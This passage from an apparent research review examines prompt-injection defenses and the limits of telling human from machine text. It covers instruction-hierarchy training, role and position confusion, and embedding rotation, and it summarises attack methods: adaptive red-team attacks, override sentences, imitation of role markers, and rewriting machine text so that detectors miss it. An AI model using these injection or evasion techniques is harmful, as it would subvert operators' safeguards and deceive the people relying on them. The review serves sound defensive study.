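Developers have tried to train models to respect role labels. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training them on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking much like OpenAI's chain of command. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's recent version of this training, which defines correct behaviour by narrowing a set of acceptable responses.

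Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a developer requires answers in French and the user asks for a summary, the model should summarise in French. If the user instead asks for an answer only in English, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request.

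Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks of this kind with reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that passed checks by simple programs. A second model wrote the lower-ranked messages, tested them against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them to make it fail. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, to keep GPT-5-Mini from learning to refuse everything.

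Robustness rose from an average of 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections. But these attacks were mostly fixed in advance, and a real attacker can change an attempt that fails. The researchers therefore paid 127 people to keep refining their attacks. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of task type and system, shared among those who succeeded.

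| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second check on each response | 43 | 7.1% |

The training cut successful attacks by about two thirds, even though people tried harder against the trained model. That is a large practical gain, but an agent that handles thousands of messages would still be exposed. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the trained model, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. The second check slowed the climb but did not stop it. The trained model also did modestly worse in ordinary use, with its win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

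### Learning the position instead of the role

A model could get these results by learning what attacks look like, without getting any better at tracking who wrote what. Guo and colleagues put the adversarial messages only in lower-ranked roles, so suspicious phrasing and low rank always appeared together. We therefore can't tell from their scores which of the two the model was using.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on data built along the lines that Wallace and colleagues had proposed. They gave the original and fine-tuned models system prompts that told them to refuse certain requests, then added a sentence telling them to ignore those limits, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. A system prompt can legitimately lift its own limits, so a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the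 sentence is in the system prompt. The original model did this to some extent, refusing 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model was less sensitive to role, refusing 99.8% and 99.2% of the time.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. The model first learned to rely on the type of task, so swapping the contents of the system and user messages left most of its answers unchanged. After they added swapped examples to the training data, it learned to favour text near the beginning of the input. The model's success rate against one attack fell from 100% to below 50% when they put a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction.

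Those sentences might have distracted the model in some other way, so Wang and colleagues inserted empty filler instead, and then tried changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Both changes had the same effect. As the main instruction moved away from the beginning, the model gradually stopped treating it as privileged.

Ye and colleagues found a matching pattern in gpt-oss-20b's activations. A correctly labelled system prompt placed 100 tokens into the input had a system score of 5%, while unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100%.

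Position can also affect a model's behaviour more than the role label does. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed but varying how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. In tasks such as choosing a tool or writing a file, the models followed an operator's policy at the start of the input less often when it was in a real system or developer message than when it was in a user message with a plain-text label. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 6 to 49 points.

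Role labels have some effect. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared instructions in a system message with the same instructions placed first in a user message. The system message raised compliance by 19 to 45 points in three of eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, in which Ye and colleagues found strong role confusion. It made almost no difference in two models and lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points in three. Some of these drops may have come from splitting the instructions between two messages, which Laddha and colleagues found greatly weakens the first line. Even so, a developer can't assume a higher-ranked label will make a model more obedient.

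### Building the source into the input

Models may rely on such cues partly because they have only a weak signal of where text came from. Before processing a token, a model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes the problem formally. If trusted and untrusted text form one sequence and the same function converts both, a token has the same embedding in either text, so the embedding by itself doesn't show where the token came from.

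Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position k, the first user token gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, with d set to 256 or 512. This raised Llama's success rate against one set of attacks that tried to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62%, and Gemma's from 70% to 92%. Against a set that tried to hijack the task, Llama improved only from 33% to 37%. Training stronger embeddings for the markers between messages made little difference, with Llama scoring 35% on the extraction attacks and 32% on the hijacking attacks.

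Chen and colleagues proposed structured queries in *StruQ* (2024). The approach uses markers of this sort, reserved tokens that show where instructions and data begin and end, and trains the model to use the distinction. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses similar markers as a baseline, along with a prompt explaining which part is which, and compares this with giving instructions and data different embeddings. The method, also called ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by 90 degrees, by taking the numbers in pairs and changing each pair (x, y) to (−y, x). The same word then has a different representation depending on whether it is part of an instruction or part of the data.

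Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE reduced the average success rate of injected instructions on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to its training set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45% | 36% |

The change in embeddings does seem to be responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected text the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings instead of rotating them, hardly improved on the baseline. With that method, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but much of that advantage disappeared in later layers.

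These results provide little evidence about attackers who adapt. Zverev and colleagues' main results come from fixed benchmarks, and many of the attacks in them still worked. They deliberately left out adversarial training, so their baseline isn't a full test of structured queries. The models Edelman and colleagues attacked already had reserved markers but accepted imitations of them, which is a reason to doubt any method that depends on markers alone. A rotation is harder to imitate because an attacker who controls only the text can't choose its embedding. But the model still has to learn to use the rotation, and it could learn to rely on other cues as well.

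### A "human" label would probably have the same weakness

None of these experiments compared human with machine authorship. Ye and colleagues' probes distinguished system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning text, but a user message can come from a script, so the "user" label doesn't establish that a human wrote it. Any conclusion about a "human" or "AI" label is therefore an inference.

If developers label text as human or AI in the same way they label roles, the new label would probably be no more reliable. Role labels have reserved tokens and a great deal of dedicated training, yet style, formatting and position can still outweigh them, and the new label would have less training. A machine-written request that sounded like a person might then get a person's trust despite its "AI" label, while a person who wrote stiffly might lose that trust. Telling models explicitly which source ranks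 higher may not be enough to prevent this. When Laddha and colleagues attached priority numbers to instructions and told models which number should win, no model followed the ranking in at least 95% of replies, even with only two levels.

The inference could still be wrong. Role confusion presumably arises because user text and tool output look so different in training, and models may not associate humans and machines with styles that distinct. Researchers could test this by adapting Ye and colleagues' method. They would train probes on identical passages labelled "human" and "AI", then apply them to human-written text labelled "AI" and machine-written text labelled "human". They would also need to check whether the model's actions changed with the probe's reading.

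A stronger encoding such as ASIDE might make the label harder to override, but the software would first need the correct label. An email program can identify which text arrived in an email and rotate that text's embeddings, but it usually has no record of whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email.

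## How much can a short instruction reveal about its author?

When an email has no record of its author, a program called a detector can still use the wording to judge whether a machine wrote it. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, calls this an inverse problem because the detector has to infer the source from the finished text alone. No detector can be more accurate than the differences between human and machine writing allow.

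### The overlap between human and machine messages

Suppose that anyone who wants an agent to clear some storage space chooses from only four messages, with these invented probabilities:

| Message | If a human writes it | If a machine writes it | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delete the old backups" | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| "can u delete the old backups" | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| "Please delete the outdated backups." | 20% | 35% | 20% |
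| "Please remove any backups that are no longer required." | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the human and machine probabilities are:

TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_M(x)|

Here x is a message, P_H(x) is the probability that a human writer would produce it, P_M(x) is the probability that a machine would, and the sum covers every possible message. The gaps in the table are 0, 25, 15 and 10 points, so TV is 0.25. It would be 0 if each message were equally likely to come from either kind of writer, and 1 if people and machines never produced the same message.

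Schnell uses TV to work out the smallest possible error. Assume that half of all messages are human and that the detector knows every probability exactly. Its best rule is to name whichever source is more likely to produce the message it sees. It is then wrong whenever the message came from the less likely source, so each message adds ½ min{P_H(x), P_M(x)} to the average error. For any two numbers, min{a, b} = ½(a + b − |a − b|). Since each set of probabilities adds up to one, the smaller values add up to 1 − TV, and the smallest average error is

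½ Σ min{P_H(x), P_M(x)} = ½(1 − TV)

In the example this is 37.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better program can get closer to this figure but can't beat it.

Humans and machines are equally likely to write the message "delete the old backups", so reading it should not change a detector's estimate of which one wrote it. Other messages provide some evidence, but none provides certainty. Schnell shows that certainty would require a message that a human could not have written. Even a sentence that machines write a hundred times as often as people do could have come from a person.

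### Why more text helps

Operators often care more about one kind of error than the other. The false-positive rate is the share of human text wrongly flagged as machine-written, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine text correctly flagged. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) uses the rule that the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. In the backup example, this limits a detector with a 5% false-positive rate to catching at most 30% of machine messages. The best such detector actually catches only 10%, by flagging the last message half the time.

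Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that covers all thresholds at once. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, where 50% is guessing. They proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of human and machine text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.2, no detector can score a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text more than 68% of the time. To catch 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

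Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that TV will shrink as models improve, but their evidence is limited to a toy language and rough estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a much older model. Even if TV doesn't fall by itself, someone who wants to lower it probably can. In an experiment in *TRACER* (2026), people saw two dialogues and had to pick the one with a real user. They were right over 98% of the time when the other dialogue came from a general-purpose model posing as a user, but 49.5% of the time when it came from a model trained to imitate users. This result doesn't prove that TV was close to zero, because a program might still detect differences that people miss.

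In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more than one text to examine. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences add up if the posts are independent and all have the same origin. In the backup example, using two messages instead of one raises TV from 0.25 to 0.41 and lowers the best possible error from 37.5% to 29%. With thirty messages, the error falls below 6%.

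Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to tell human from machine writing grows roughly with 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance between the two for a single sample. If that distance halves, a detector needs about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

These results are compatible because both papers use the same bound. Sadasivan and colleagues examine how the bound changes as human and machine writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues hold the difference fixed and add samples. An agent judging a single instruction has only one sample, and Garland points out that the prospect of eventual detection doesn't help in that case if δ is small.

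Counting each token as a separate sample doesn't solve this because, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes, the tokens in a document are not independent. After "delete the old", the word "backups" adds very little evidence about the author. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to dependent text, but stronger dependence means more text is needed.

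Some machine text also reads exactly as a person would have written it. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, include this in an upper limit on TV. For a text made of n sequences, in which a share α of the machine's writing is human-like, the limit is

1 − (1 − δ)^(n(1 − α))

A machine text that is half human-like therefore has the same limit as a fully machine-like text half as long. For "delete the old backups", α is probably close to one, which puts the limit close to zero.

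An agent could get more evidence by pooling everything it has received from the same account. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tried this on Twitter accounts in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, and one of their detectors had an AUROC of 72% on single posts and about 97% when they averaged its scores over 20 posts per account. Pooling suits a bot that writes all its own posts, but it is much less suitable for a colleague who types some requests and has an assistant write others. It also may not help if a thief takes over her account, because the thief may need to send only one request.

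The agent could also question the sender. Schnell compares detection with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. If she chooses the best questions, she learns at least as much as she would from a fixed text. But a machine can answer follow-up questions too, so she learns more only if she finds questions that people and machines answer differently.

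### Detection from 10 to 200 tokens

Instructions to agents are often short. In a software project described in *Codified Context* (2026), over 80% of the 2,801 human prompts to a coding agent had 100 words or fewer. User messages in *BigCodeArena* (2025), a comparison of coding models, averaged 292 characters, or roughly 50 words. Instructions also leave little room for personal style, since they have to name an action and an object. Garland argues that, for this reason, tasks with a constrained format make human and machine writing more alike.

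Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured how much worse detectors perform on short text. They took human passages from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, and had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, write passages on the same topics. They cut the passages to lengths between 10 and 200 tokens and ran three open detectors on them. Two of these, log-likelihood and log-rank, score how well GPT-2 predicts each token. The third, Binoculars, compares how predictable the text is to two related models. Each detector flags a text as machine-written if the text's score passes a threshold.

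A threshold set on long text can fail badly on short text. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, just as 10 coin tosses are more likely than 200 to come up at least 60% heads. If human text has the same average score at every length, more of the short texts will land above the threshold by chance. For a threshold with false-positive rate α at n₀ tokens, Janga and Zhan calculate the rate at n tokens as

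α(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, and z is chosen so that Φ(z) = 1 − α. A threshold set at 200 tokens to flag 5% of human text should then flag 36% of it at 10 tokens. The measured figure for Binoculars was 29.4%.

The same procedure with log-likelihood produced a false-positive rate of only 1.0% at 10 tokens. Human text gets a lower average log-likelihood score when it is short, presumably because GPT-2 has less context for its predictions, so few short texts, human or machine, reach the threshold. As a result, fewer human texts are misclassified, but more machine texts are missed. An operator who knew only the rates at 200 tokens couldn't tell whether to expect more false positives or more missed machine texts at shorter lengths.

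Setting a separate threshold for each length solves the false-positive problem. Over 300 random splits of the data, the rate averaged about 5% for every detector at every length. The table shows how much machine text each detector caught with these thresholds in the main test.

| Detector | 10 tokens | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 3.7% | 5.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 20.8% | 36.3% |
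| Log-rank | 2.9% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 37.0% |
| Binoculars | 10.5% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 21.6% | 29.3% | 59.1% |

On 10-token texts, a log-likelihood detector flagged 3.7% of machine text and 4.8% of human text as machine-written, so it was no better than flagging at random. Even the Binoculars detector missed about nine in ten machine texts at that length and four in ten at 200 tokens.

Janga and Zhan also give a formula for the length a detector needs. Suppose its score is an average over tokens, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ per token for human text, and μ₁ and σ₁ for machine text. To catch a share 1 − β of machine text at a false-positive rate of α, it needs at least

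n* = (1/ρ) × [(z_{1−α} σ₀ + z_{1−β} σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]²

tokens. Each z is the point on a standard normal distribution with the share in its subscript below it. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, allows for dependence. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 100 tokens are worth 50 independent ones. As in Chakraborty and colleagues' result, halving the gap between human and machine scores quadruples the length required.

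Using the scores measured at 200 tokens, the formula gives an estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text at a 5% false-positive rate. This is an extrapolation, since Janga and Zhan tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, and it assumes that average scores don't change with length, although they did. The estimate is still far longer than an ordinary instruction.

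### How far these rates apply to instructions

A test of three open detectors and two small generators can't show what every detector could do. Commercial detectors, language models used as judges, and detectors trained on the right kind of text may do better. Trokhymovych and colleagues had models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the resulting text. On posts of up to 50 characters, the best of these detectors reached an AUROC of 92%, compared with 62% for the best detector that needed no training.

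Under Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, an AUROC of 92% is possible only if TV is at least 0.6, so these very short human and machine posts must have differed a great deal. Shortness alone therefore doesn't make detection impossible. However, casual posts have more room for slang, jokes and odd spelling than a request to delete some files. The trained detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar material. Across posts of all lengths, their AUROC fell from 96–97% on the researchers' own test data to 71–72% on posts from real Twitter bots.

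Janga and Zhan's results also varied a lot with the kind of text. At 50 tokens, Binoculars caught 41.4% of machine text in the style of Amazon reviews but only 10.5% in the style of Wikipedia. The log-likelihood threshold, set on all three collections together, wrongly flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia text and 0.8% of human news text. None of the collections consisted of instructions, so an operator would have to measure the rates again on real requests.

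An average false-positive rate can also hide unfair treatment of particular people. Garland considers an institution that wants a false-positive rate below 1% for every writer, including the one whose writing is closest to a machine's, with a TV of 0.05 between them. The detector can then catch at most 6% of machine text. In an office, that writer might be someone who writes brief, correct, standard requests.

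### What a flag is worth

An agent needs to know how likely it is that a flagged instruction is machine-written. That depends both on how common machine-written instructions are and on the detector's error rates, which are measured on text of known origin.

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 instructions of 50 tokens each and checks them with a detector as accurate as Binoculars is at that length. The detector catches 21.6% of machine text and wrongly flags 4.9% of human text. The table compares the results when machines wrote half the instructions and when they wrote 1%.

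| | Half machine-written | 1% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions flagged | 1,080 | 22 |
| Human instructions flagged | 245 | 485 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 4% |
| Machine instructions not flagged | 3,920 | 78 |
| Machine-written share of unflagged instructions | 45% | 0.8% |

When machines write half the instructions, most flags are correct, but the detector misses most of the machine text. An agent that treated every unflagged instruction as human would be wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% error rate without the detector. When machines write 1% of the instructions, the agent would question 485 human requests for every 22 machine ones it caught.

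Even a much better detector can be wrong most of the times it flags a text, if few texts are machine-written. In Schnell's example, a detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. Only 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of texts are machine-written, compared with 95% when half are.

A flag from the detector in the table is moderate evidence that a machine wrote the instruction. It multiplies the odds of machine authorship by about 4.4, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. The absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a human wrote the instruction, because it multiplies those odds by about 0.82, the false-negative rate (0.784) divided by the true-negative rate (0.951).

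The operator may not know how likely an instruction is to be machine-written before reading it. *RealSWE* (2026) examines the first request in each session of coding-agent logs. Over half of the requests recorded as the user's were text that an agent had written or that another tool had wrapped in its own wording. Most of the agent-written ones came from a single feature of one product, so the share could easily be very different in another office or after a software update. According to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), total variation distance (TV) also limits how accurately such shares can be estimated from wording.

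A flag is even weaker evidence about whether a request is legitimate. In the earlier example, knowing for certain that a request came from a machine multiplied the odds that it was illegitimate by four. A flag from the detector in the table would multiply those odds by only about 2.2, and the absence of a flag would lower them by about 11%, assuming the detector works equally well on legitimate and illegitimate requests. An attacker could weaken this evidence further by choosing a plain sentence such as "delete the old backups".

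## How well can detectors and language models tell people from machines?

The open detectors that Janga and Zhan tried on short passages are among the simplest available. An operator could instead buy a commercial detector, or ask a capable language model whether a person or a machine wrote a message. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) compared these options with human judges on the same conversations.

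The conversations came from an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, in which a person chatted by text for five minutes with a human and a machine, then had to pick the human. Hager and colleagues gave 557 of these pairs of conversations to automated judges. The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Llama-405B and Eliza, a 1960s program that replies by matching keywords. In about half of the pairs, the machine had instructions to play a nerdy, introverted college student.

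GPTZero, a commercial detector, picked the human in 89.4% of pairs. The best language models were Claude Opus 4.6, at 77.9%, and GPT-5.5, at 75.9%. The people who had held the conversations scored 54.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weaker models did no better than guessing. Extra reasoning didn't always help, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.2% without reasoning and 58.4% with the maximum amount.

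These averages conceal a large effect of the persona:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

When the machine was given the persona, people took it for the human about 60% of the time. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. Anyone trying to pass a machine off as a person would probably give it a persona, so the last column matters more for security than the average does.

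### Why choosing between two dialogues is easier

An agent usually has to judge a single message rather than a matched pair of one human and one machine text. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to text that seems more human. With a pair, it only has to pick the text with the higher score, so it can be right even when the human text scores unusually low, as long as the machine text scores lower. With a single text, it has to compare the score to a threshold, and it will mislabel a human text that scores below it.

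If human and machine scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are d′ standard deviations apart, the expected accuracy is

Φ(d′/√2) for a pair, and Φ(d′/2) for a single text.

Here Φ(z) is again the share of a normal distribution below z. The formula for a single text assumes that half of all texts are written by humans and that the threshold is optimal.

GPTZero classified 77.4% of single dialogues correctly. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, which predicts 86% accuracy on pairs, so the format explains most of the gap between 77.4% and its 89.4% on pairs. The same formulas convert Opus 4.6's 77.9% on pairs to about 71% on single dialogues, and its 59.0% against personas to 56%. These conversions are rough, and they still apply to whole conversations in which an interrogator was trying to expose the machine, not to single short requests.

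### Statistical scoring and reading for meaning

Hager and colleagues class GPTZero as a statistical detector. Like the detectors Janga and Zhan tested, it scores how predictable the words are rather than whether the text makes sense. EchoPrompt is a recent statistical detector from *Once a Response, Always a Response* by Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026). Chatbots usually write in response to a request, and EchoPrompt relies on the traces this leaves in the text even after the request is gone.

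EchoPrompt puts a general sentence in front of the text, stating that an AI assistant produced what follows. It then compares two versions of a model, one trained to follow instructions and the base model from which developers made it. The score is

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ [log P_inst(x_t | c, x_<t) − log P_base(x_t | x_<t)]

where c is the added sentence, x_t is the token at position t, x_<t stands for the tokens before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last, n. Subtracting the base model's figure stops ordinary fluent phrases from counting as evidence of a machine. EchoPrompt flags the text if S exceeds a threshold.

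Bao and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95.6% for EchoPrompt on public benchmarks, compared with 90.1% for Binoculars, the best detector in Janga and Zhan's test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human text as machine-written, EchoPrompt detected 81.9% of machine text, compared with 73.1% for the strongest rival that needs no training.

A language model acting as a judge considers meaning instead, so it can notice an answer that ignores the question or a supposed teenager who knows tax law in encyclopaedic detail. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified Eliza every time because its replies are plainly mechanical, but GPTZero was right in only 59.0% of the pairs that included Eliza. Eliza's sentences don't have the statistical pattern of a modern language model, so Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero is better described as a detector of language models than of AI.

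The persona had the opposite effect, removing what a reader would find suspicious but leaving whatever pattern GPTZero uses. Combining the approaches might therefore catch some of what each misses, though Hager and colleagues did not test this.

### Which cues people and models use

A judge can fail to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text because the text contains no evidence of its origin, or because the judge doesn't use the evidence that is there. To separate these explanations, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people a short story involving something like deception or irony, a question about it, and two correct answers, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some participants had to pick the human answer and others the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same tasks, each comparing human answers with its own.

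The table gives each group's d′, a measure of how well the group told the answers apart. A d′ of zero is chance, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to roughly 84% correct for a judge with no preference for either position. A negative d′ means the judge systematically chose the wrong answer.

| Source of AI answers | Task | People | Model of the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.79 |
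| GPT-4 | Find the human answer | 1.10 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | Find the AI answer | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | Find the human answer | 0.27 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but a simple classifier still separated them from human answers with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. The classifier used 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typos. GPT-4's answers were recognisable mainly because they were longer than people's. GPT-5's were no longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many people still treated length as a sign of AI, although participants who often used chatbots were better at identifying the AI answer.

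GPT-5 used the right cues but explained poorly how it used them. It tended to name features that did affect its choices, but to misstate whether some of them pointed to a human or an AI. For example, it described detailed, analytical answers as typical of AI, but in its choices it treated detail and an analytical tone as signs of a human. An operator therefore can't check such a judge just by reading its reasons.

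Nobody told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to imitate a person in this experiment, so the results concern text that was not disguised as human. A judge that treats typos as a sign of human writing would presumably be easy to mislead.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Many detectors learn from labelled examples, and they can do very well on more text of the same kind. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained several on each of two collections, one of answers by people and ChatGPT and the other of answers to Reddit questions by people and Mistral-7B. They matched the lengths of human and machine answers so that a detector couldn't succeed by counting words. The best group of detectors had AUROCs of at least 99.4% on the collection they were trained on, but every detector in that group did worse on the other collection. GPT-4o-mini, which was only given a prompt asking it to judge,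 reached 90.9% on the Reddit questions. No detector worked reliably on both new subjects and new models.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) examined what such detectors learn. The features that most influenced their classifications differed markedly between two standard benchmarks. In one benchmark, the human texts came largely from fiction and from writers who were disguising their style, while the other used sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by learning the peculiarities of that benchmark's texts, which won't help it classify an office's email.

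Commercial detectors have had better results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open detector based on RoBERTa on text of many lengths and topics. Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or machine text for human text, and its accuracy largely held up on passages of under 50 words. Only Pangram kept its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing much machine text. This is the best evidence that a detector could work on text as short as an instruction.

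### Machines that learn to write like users

Most machine text in these tests has the style of an assistant, whereas an instruction is something a user writes. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Pangram gave real users' messages an average score of 90.2% for being human. Messages from ordinary assistant models prompted to play a user scored 0–3%, but those from models trained on real users' messages to write the user's side of a conversation also scored high. Pangram's near-perfect record may therefore depend on machine text sounding like an assistant.

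Assistants prompted to act as users are rather unconvincing. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), their messages are wordier and more readable than real ones, with fewer grammatical errors, and a model trained on real messages writes more like real users. Human readers in the *TRACER* experiment could also tell machines from people with over 98% accuracy, but ordinary fine-tuning was enough to cut that to 61.8%.

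The best judges in Inverse Turing Bench were released after the machines they were judging, and may have seen those machines' output in training. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found signs of such an advantage in a related task, identifying which model family had written a text. Accuracy was 33.8% when the model that wrote the text had probably appeared in the judge's training data and 14.9% when it was newer. Models were also best at recognising their own family, which may have helped GPT-5 judge GPT-5's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Judges may lack these advantages against an attacker, who can use a model they have never encountered.

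*Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) tested how well three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, could tell human from AI players in a group game. They beat chance but did much worse than people, and many versions did barely better than always answering "human". Their performance often levelled off or declined as the conversation got longer. A judge that tends to answer "human" would trust many machine messages as if people had written them.

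### Trained human readers

People can do much better than the interrogators in Inverse Turing Bench. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 native speakers who worked with or studied language models. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 collections of text in nine languages, and were right every time on some Russian and Italian news. The clues they cited included a feeling for local culture, and concrete names and numbers, which machine text often lacked.

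Most of these tests, however, used pairs of texts. Accuracy was 50.1% on short Arabic tweets, which the reader had to judge one at a time. Accuracy was more than 20 points lower on single texts than on pairs, and the researchers attribute part of that gap to the format, though the kinds of text also differed. Even with pairs, the reader of Vietnamese Wikipedia articles scored only 50.7%. A short instruction is probably closer to these hard cases than to the news articles.

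Expertise in a subject does not make up for inexperience with machine text. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts in motivational interviewing, a form of counselling, read transcripts with human or AI therapists. They marked 57% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts and 60% of Gemma 3's as AI, but also 51% of the human therapists', and the differences were not statistically significant. The experts agreed with each other little more often than chance would predict.

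### Rewriting to evade detection

Rewording machine text with another program can help it pass as human. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) tested this on Reddit comments. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o-mini lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 79% to 68%, and that of another statistical detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 71% to 59%. Training the writing model against Fast-DetectGPT was more effective. It lowered that detector's AUROC from 65% to 35%, which means the detector tended to rate the machine comments as more human than the human ones.

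However, the altered text kept much of the original model's style. Rivera Soto and colleagues also tested a detector that compares a text with 100 samples of the model's normal output, using a network trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author, whatever their subject. Averaged over all conditions, its AUROC was 95%, compared with 66% for Fast-DetectGPT and 70% for Binoculars. A similar detector that used the same 100 samples but compared meaning instead of style reached only 73%, so the samples alone do not explain the result.

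The researchers then built a rewriter meant both to evade detection and to match a particular person's style. When given a single document, every detector they tried failed to catch its output, including the one based on style. Detection became possible again with more documents from the same source.

This evasion works best against an agent judging a single instruction. The agent would also need samples from the model the attacker used, which the attacker won't disclose. Commercial tools to "humanise" text may be less of a threat. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was largely robust to them, though the other detectors' results varied from case to case.

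### False accusations

Detectors can also harm honest writers by mistaking their work for a machine's, and some groups may be affected more than others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays. This is probably because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and constructions, which makes their text predictable, and the detectors treated predictable text as machine-written.

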